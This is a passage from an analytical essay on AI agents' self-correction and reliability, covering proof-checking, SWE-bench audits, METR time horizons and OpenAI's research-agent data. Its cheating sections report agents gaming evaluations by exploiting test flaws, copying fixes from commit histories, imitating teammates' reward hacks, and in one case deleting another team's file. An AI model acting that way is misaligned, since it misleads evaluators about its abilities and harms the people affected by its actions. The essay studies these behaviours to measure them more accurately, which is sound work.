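The length of the proofs also suggests that the models corrected errors as they worked. Suppose a 200-page proof contains 4,000 inferences and any uncorrected error ruins it. By the formula for horizon length, a system must leave fewer than one error in about 5,800 inferences to have a 50% chance of getting the whole proof right. Even a 9% chance requires fewer than one in about 1,700. GPT-5 made roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps when it only had to add numbers. Models are very unlikely to be nearly that accurate at research mathematics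 on the first try, so they very probably find and fix many of their mistakes.

One reason to be careful about how much the informal proofs show is that we hear only about the arguments that passed. If a company put a hundred of a model's arguments into Lean and announced the ten that worked, every announced proof would have been right before it was checked, but the model's own judgement would have been wrong nine times out of ten. To estimate how often informal proofs are right, we would need to know how many failed.

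Translating a proof into Lean can also improve it. When Lean rejects an inference, the model may find a small gap in the original argument, fill it and carry on. The finished Lean version shows that the theorem is true but not how many gaps the model had to fill, so the informal proof may have had the right idea and still needed correction.

Even so, the results are much better than the early experiments on self-correction gave reason to expect. Olympiad models wrote complete proofs with nobody correcting them, and research models produced long arguments that passed expert or formal checks. Current systems can correct many of their own mathematical errors without Lean. In systems with several agents, the agent that finds an error may not be the one that made it, so this ability may belong to the system more than to any one agent.

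### From theorems to other work

Self-correction is easier in mathematics than in most work because the definitions and assumptions settle whether each inference is valid. In principle, an agent can find any mistake in its proof by rereading it carefully enough. Rereading the faulty discount routine would not help our migration agent, because the code does not show how Oracle behaves, and the agent may see no reason to run a test.

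A mathematical agent can also abandon a bad approach and lose only the computing power it used. If it works for two hours on a false lemma, it can delete the lemma and start again. A user can therefore run thousands of agents and keep only the best result. An agent that sends invoices or deletes customer records cannot work this way, because even its failed attempts have consequences. An agent that completes 9% of the migrations it tries is also of little use to someone who needs one particular migration, even if the completed ones are impressive.

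The goal of a proof stays the same, too. The Riemann hypothesis did not change while Claude was working on it, and Lean can keep the exact statement available to an agent throughout. In a migration, the company may decide halfway through to keep an old feature or drop a new one. The agent then has to work out which finished parts were right when it wrote them but are now wrong, and none of the results in mathematics tested this.

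## What software engineering benchmarks show

Software benchmarks usually set a fixed goal, as theorem proving in Lean does, but they check the result less strictly, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. High scores are therefore stronger evidence of agents' ability to fix faults that show up when they run the code than of their ability to find faults the tests miss.

### From a reported problem to a score

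The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Each task starts with an issue (a fault report or change request) that the project's developers have already dealt with. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code).

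One issue concerned Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a program called Django's login function without a username, the function still searched the database for a user. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop if the username or password is missing.

After the agent submits its patch, a program runs the hidden tests, all of which the patch must pass. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the patch fixes the issue. Others already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken something else.

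To succeed, an agent has to understand the issue, find the right place in a large project, write the change and avoid side effects. This requires some planning and careful execution but little progress tracking, because most changes are small. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines in the tasks studied in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

The agent also starts with a report of an error that someone else has noticed, so it only has to detect mistakes in its own fix. Our migration agent would have a much easier job if it received an issue reporting that customers without a discount get invoices without a total. Instead, it has marked the discount routine as done and has no reason to look at it again.

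### What an agent learns from running code

An agent working on the Django issue can write a short script that calls the login function without a username and counts the database searches. If the count is not zero after the agent's change, the patch doesn't work. The agent can then run the project's existing tests, and if one fails, the output usually shows which test it was and the line where it failed. This often takes only seconds or minutes, and the agent can undo its changes and try again.

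Most other work gives an agent no such signal. A badly worded contract clause produces no error message, and nobody may notice it until a dispute years later. The signal probably helps explain why software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study solved most of their tasks even after making a mistake.

The agent gets the weakest feedback on the behaviour it has to change. The existing tests usually passed despite the fault, so they can show that a patch broke something but not that it fixed the issue. To check the fix, the agent needs to write its own test, but if the agent has misread the issue, the test may repeat the mistake.

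A pass is therefore some evidence of self-verification, but the score does not show how much the agent relied on it. Suppose one agent writes a correct patch on its first try for 80% of tasks and never repairs the rest. A second agent gets 40% right on its first try, then runs tests and repairs two thirds of its wrong patches, so it also scores 80%. If neither could run code, the first agent would still score 80%, but the second might drop to 40%.

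### Faulty tests and remembered solutions

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. 500 of those tasks became SWE-bench Verified, which companies widely used to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

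OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the solution, so they reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

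In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before its behaviour is tested. In another task, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the agent is given the description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a score of 80.9% would leave little room for improvement.

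The other problem was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. Given a hint about the Django login issue that mentioned only the username, GPT-5.2 also supplied the check for a missing password. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django fix from the task's ID alone.

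These examples do not show how much contamination raised the scores. GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible is a better clue. Those tasks are worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

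Faulty tests make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A model that has memorized the fix also has no mistake to detect or repair, so passing the tests is not evidence of self-correction.

### Newer benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are larger, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files, according to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*. But a few months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

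An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken. Many had the same faults as before, but some had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written, which roughly matches OpenAI's counts when tasks with lenient tests are excluded.

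A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these, but in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

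Other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, ChainSWE and SWE Refactor Bench, test a wider range of work.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix one issue, usually with a small change | 80.9%, best score in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make a larger change to an existing project | 80.3%, best score by July 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete one of 89 varied command-line tasks | 81.8% with one attempt in Rahman and colleagues' tests |
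| ChainSWE | Fix a series of bugs, building on its own earlier work | 36.5% of bugs |
| SWE Refactor Bench | Move a whole project to a new technology | 17% of runs did so and passed every fixed test |

The ChainSWE and SWE Refactor Bench figures are not best scores, so the table makes the gap between small and large jobs look bigger than it is. But the SWE Refactor Bench figure is too high, because other agents later found faults in most of the runs counted as successes. Only 28 of the 520 runs, about 5%, had no known fault.

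### When maintainers review the patches

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared hidden tests with a full review of an agent's code. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The developers who maintain the projects had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. About 38% of the agent's attempts (±19 percentage points) passed the maintainers' hidden tests. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches, each for a different issue, and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without substantial further work.

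| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so the exact percentages in the last column mean little. Still, one of the four had a fault in its core function that neither the agent nor the maintainers' tests had caught, and all four lacked adequate tests for the new code. The agent may have checked its work in other ways, but without adequate tests, the next developer, or the agent in its next session, may not notice if a later change breaks that code.

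METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it did not maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent used a simple scaffold, so the result may be worse than it would be with other projects and scaffolds.

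In METR's larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them not to reject a patch for lacking tests of its own.

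The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Without it, acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test scores.

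The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good human patches and good AI patches. They may not be, because some could have recognised human code already in their project. But the maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready, and counting patches they rated more than 80% ready produced a similar gap.

On average, about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and about 32% met the maintainers' standard after adjustment. If that standard is the right one, the tests caught only about two thirds of the unacceptable patches. Many of the unacceptable patches that passed were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue, so both the tests and the agent had missed a real error.

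METR found little sign that the tests rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed some failing patches for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. OpenAI did find that many tests reject correct solutions, but it examined only tasks that o3 struggled with, where unfair tests are likely to be much more common.

Newer models mostly failed in less serious ways. Claude Opus 4 was barely more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce a patch that maintainers accepted, but many of its rejected patches now worked and were only badly written. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. Test scores also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates. This is weak evidence that the gap between them is growing, because most of the difference disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

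These rejections do not prove that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. However, fixing code after a maintainer's review would show only that an agent can repair errors somebody else finds. Current models are much stronger than those in the study and may need less help.

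### Passes gained by cheating

Benchmarks can also overestimate agents that cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute has found cheating in all of its capability tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

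Cheating rates differ widely between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, was 4.1%, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance.

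These rates do not measure how many SWE-bench passes come from cheating, because the scenarios are different and Gray Swan also counts crossing boundaries an agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

An agent's instructions and surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. This resembles self-conditioning, because a bad example in the context makes more bad work likely. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent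 copying if other agents can still see it.

Passing a test by cheating is not evidence of self-correction, even if the run looks like a repair. Suppose our migration agent compares invoices, sees a blank total and removes that customer from the comparison. The failed check now passes, just as it would if the agent had fixed the discount routine. The agent detected the error but didn't fix it, so the next customer without a discount will still get a faulty invoice. An agent that copies a finished solution may never have made an error that needed correcting.

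Hidden tests make some kinds of cheating harder because an agent can't edit tests it has no access to, but the agent may still find the solution elsewhere. Before counting a pass as a repair, researchers need to check from the trajectory that the agent changed the faulty code and did not just copy the answer.

### What a single issue leaves out

If an agent has neither cheated nor remembered the answer, a high SWE-bench score shows that it can fix a local fault when it is given a description of the problem and can run the code. This skill is an important part of long autonomous work. In our migration, an agent with it could probably repair the discount routine once a comparison of invoices had exposed the fault.

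Agents in these benchmarks do not have to decide what is worth doing. OpenAI notes that issues and patches in open-source projects often come out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. By the time an issue becomes a benchmark task, people have already agreed that the change is worth making and what the software should do. An agent running a project alone would have to make these decisions itself, and a test suite doesn't measure whether anyone wants the feature it has spent a week building.

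The score also doesn't show whether the agent can judge quality without tests. Training on checkable answers may not help much with this, because it rewards code that passes the checks even if the code is hard to maintain. METR raises the possibility of using language models to judge qualities such as maintainability, so that training could reward them too. But the maintainers in its later study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so it would be hard to decide which judgements the models should learn to match.

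Each SWE-bench task starts with a project that people have maintained and ends when the agent submits its patch. If the agent solves the problem by copying the same code into five files, it never has to update all five later. On ChainSWE, agents fixed far fewer bugs when they had to build on their own earlier work. Some of that drop may come from simple errors they left behind, and some from poor design. In a migration, an agent might decide early to store every date as text. The first routines could pass their tests, and the problem would appear only when a later routine had to sort orders by date.

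## Time horizons and reliability across repeated attempts

METR's time horizon is meant to measure how an agent's success changes as tasks get longer. A SWE-bench score can't show this because its tasks are all of roughly similar size. METR's tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29%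 of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs the agent on each task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating, and METR changes those scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success, p, from the time the task takes a person, t:

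ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β controls how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task length t divides the odds by the same factor. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

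Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The last column of this table gives the predictions of Ord's half-life model, in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

| Time the task takes a person | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
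| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

On the logistic curve, the agent's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. The values in the two columns are close for short tasks and far apart for long ones, where METR has the least data.

METR did not derive the logistic curve from a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of math problems, calls the curve a convenient form and not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. Fitting an exponential decline like the one in the last column ranked the models in much the same order.

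### What the number means

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. METR rejects the common interpretation that an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can work alone for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might do an eight-hour task in one hour. It might also run all night on a task far beyond its time horizon and fail.

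METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, so its professionals know no more about the project than a new employee would. Somebody who had maintained the ordering software for years could probably fix the discount routine much faster than they could. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may therefore fail at work that takes such an expert much less than two hours.

METR treats a large amount of work as many short tasks if people could do the parts separately. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

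This definition leaves out one kind of reliability that long autonomous work needs. If our migration agent had to translate three hundred unrelated routines, METR would treat the job as three hundred short tasks. Each could be well within the agent's time horizon, yet the agent could still be almost certain to get at least one wrong. A long time horizon does not guarantee success at long, repetitive work, such as the running sums that models got wrong in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

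### How precise the estimates are

METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks after its first paper. The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also noted that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone often made a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

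Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The new estimate was still within the old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR had also switched to a different scaffold, the software that runs the agents. When it compared the two scaffolds on the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, so the measured time horizon depends partly on the scaffold.

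The human completion times used to measure task length add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. METR averages only successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up, it counts as a one-hour task. Accounting for the failures increases the estimated length of such tasks and raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

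The trend is more certain than any single estimate. The doubling time of time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's time horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

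The doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR found about 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

### Longer tasks and judgement tasks in November 2026

By May 2026, the strongest models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next set of results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a warning in the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new collection of tasks includes much longer ones and more open-ended ones.

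Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the new horizon is 7.5 times METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. That is just under three doublings in the roughly ten months since METR published its estimate, which fits the reported rate.

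If a 40-hour estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, as was common with the older tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. The uncertainty could well be greater. Paying several professionals to spend a week on the same task is expensive, and the human times for the new tasks are again estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

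METR also gave models tasks from AI research that require judgement and cannot be checked quickly. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the first task conflict. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed test useful. The same article says METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. METR's own phrases are better evidence than a journalist's paraphrase, and they describe a model close to the threshold and improving. The first two reports could perhaps both be true, if a design can be borderline acceptable without being one that METR would use, but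 Faisal's account would still conflict with METR's rating.

On either account, models are much weaker here than on software tasks. One likely reason is that a badly designed test produces no error message, and judging a design takes much the same skill as producing one. Training may matter too, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly check the result. METR's scores can't distinguish between these explanations, since they measure the finished design and not whether the model noticed its weaknesses. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real ones set by its employees.

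### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have, or that cheating doesn't matter. Leaving the run out assumes that the model would have done about as well on that task as on others of the same length. Of the three methods, counting the runs as failures always gives the lowest time horizon, and counting them as successes always gives the highest.

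The two larger figures are also extrapolations. In the spring, METR's collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a time horizon of 71 hours requires extending the curve to more than twice the length of the longest task. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, a few runs on the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, and changing their scores can move that point by days.

The strict count is the most useful for studying self-correction, because a model that passes by cheating has not corrected its error. It may still underestimate the model's ability, because some of the runs that involved cheating might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible.

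### When the same agent tries the same task again

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. GPT-5 had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

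GPT-5 either succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six on about two thirds of these tasks. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, this would have happened on only about 3% of them. The tasks therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for GPT-5, although they take people about the same time.

Across all 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task were either all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. The fitted curve predicts about 60%, assuming that a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a human and that the runs are independent. Even 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

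This is strong evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks. In the simplest form of Ord's half-life model, an agent is equally likely to succeed at any two tasks that take people the same time. GPT-5's results are inconsistent with that. They are compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, provided the rate differs between tasks. Six final scores don't show whether the agent was more likely to fail early or late in a run.

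Passing all six runs of a task is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run passes all six 53% of the time, and even one with a 61% chance does so about one time in twenty. Six successes in a row would therefore be poor grounds for letting an agent do the task a thousand times unchecked.

The split also limits how much an agent gains by retrying, as it did in Iyengar's mathematics data. GPT-5 solved only about two thirds of the tasks at least once in six attempts, whereas it would have solved 98% if it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task. More attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped with the remaining third.

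Consistent failures and mixed results also suggest different causes. An agent should avoid or catch a random slip in some runs, which leads to mixed results. A gap in its knowledge, such as not knowing how PostgreSQL treats a missing row, affects every run. A broken task can also cause consistent failure, for example if its scoring program rejects correct solutions. Consistent success is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have made no mistakes or may have repaired them all.

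### Does twice the human time mean twice the difficulty?

METR's curve treats each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal increase in difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that only the best pupils answer correctly is rated as hard. Nguyen and Fithian treated the models as the pupils and METR's tasks as the questions.

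Researchers replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula, where t is task length, with a flexible curve that could rise at any speed but never fall. For most task lengths the curve was close to a straight line, as METR assumes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes a few minutes. Progress from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

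To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted results on the fifth. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models of the GPT-4 era with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimated horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

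In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR reported. Their estimates of each model's general ability, which do not depend on converting difficulty into minutes, matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly once both were on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be a very good measure of ability even where its minutes should not be taken literally.

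Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks matters more now that METR has added some. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human completion time beyond a day. If the relationship has another flat stretch, say between two days and a week, a model could cross it with only a small gain in ability, and the chart would show a large jump. The link between human time and difficulty can be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time barely predicted whether AI systems would succeed at understanding videos, and another study that found it a poor predictor across a wide range of work tasks.

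### Inconsistency on easy questions

Models can be unreliable even on very short tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

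Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Simple probability can account for the drop in score when a model must answer correctly on every try. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. A user who sees a score of 97% may not expect at least one wrong answer in about one of every seven such series. These errors matter for an agent because it answers many easy questions during a long job.

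Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This would make sense if reasoning can correct a bad inference but adds no information about an image the model has misread. An agent that misreads a button on a screen has the same problem, and its best remedy may be to click the button and see what happens.

### Whether longer time horizons come from error correction

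An agent that never corrected its mistakes would struggle with METR's longest tasks, because work such as debugging a complicated system involves many failed attempts. Agents that complete tasks which take people a working week therefore very probably correct many errors, using the error messages and test results that software provides. The time horizon doesn't measure how much of their success comes from these corrections.

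An agent's time horizon can also lengthen because it gets more steps right or needs fewer of them. METR explains that agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write, run and revise it, and they have less to look up. Suppose an agent needs 70 steps for a two-hour task, gets 99% of its steps right and never repairs a mistake. It completes the task about half the time. A newer model that needs only 35 steps, with the same step accuracy and no repairs, succeeds 70% of the time. If it also needs half as many steps on longer tasks, its time horizon doubles to four hours. The improvement comes from having fewer chances to make a mistake, since the newer model is no better at noticing or fixing one.

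Knowledge could also raise a model's time horizon without any change in its self-correction. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed may have required one fact that it did not have, and a later model that had learned the fact might solve them every time.

Researchers could measure how much correction contributes by scoring each agent's first complete solution as well as its final one, as Luo and colleagues did on Terminal-Bench. On METR's tasks, this would give every agent two time horizons. Suppose the agent in the table above succeeded on 33% of two-hour tasks with its first solutions and 50% with its final ones. If both curves had the same slope, checking and repair after the first solution would have doubled its time horizon from one hour to two. The comparison would still miss any mistakes the agent corrected before it had a complete solution, and these could be most of its mistakes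 on a task that takes a working week.

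## What agents achieve in real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores most of the results. In a real job, the instructions are often vague, the agent may not know things that every colleague knows, and somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Records of real work therefore cover more of what an agent needs to work alone, but they are harder to interpret because nobody controls which tasks the agents get or when a person steps in to help.

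### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The most detailed records from inside a company come from OpenAI, which tracks how its researchers use coding agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At a typical daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. A researcher can't follow every step of four agents at once, so they must work unsupervised at least some of the time.

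Running time measures activity, not the quality of the work, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed without human intervention. It published new estimates in November in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
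|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded unaided on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) counts the other 75% as failures, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

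In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents complete 13% of tasks unaided and more than half of all successes involve help, the total success rate is above 26%. A researcher willing to help now and then therefore gets much more from an agent than you would expect from the unaided rate.

A researcher who intervened may have pointed out a mistake the agent had missed, changed the plan, or supplied a password. OpenAI's figures do not separate these cases, so readers cannot tell from them how often agents failed to correct themselves.

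Agents are good at monitoring training runs, which is mostly error detection, but the errors are in a process that produces a steady stream of measurements, not in the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI's staff also report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is anecdotal evidence that agents can repair faults that somebody has already noticed. Inference code could be difficult for several reasons, including the need to know OpenAI's own systems, and the 25% figure does not show which reason matters most.

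Planning is a clearer weakness. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output in the September data, so the success rates mostly cover tasks that a person had already chosen.

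### How OpenAI counts a success

Researchers do not grade every task they delegate, so OpenAI uses an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort records of past work. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and the classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent that did the task succeeded. The September post does not explain how the classifier decides this.

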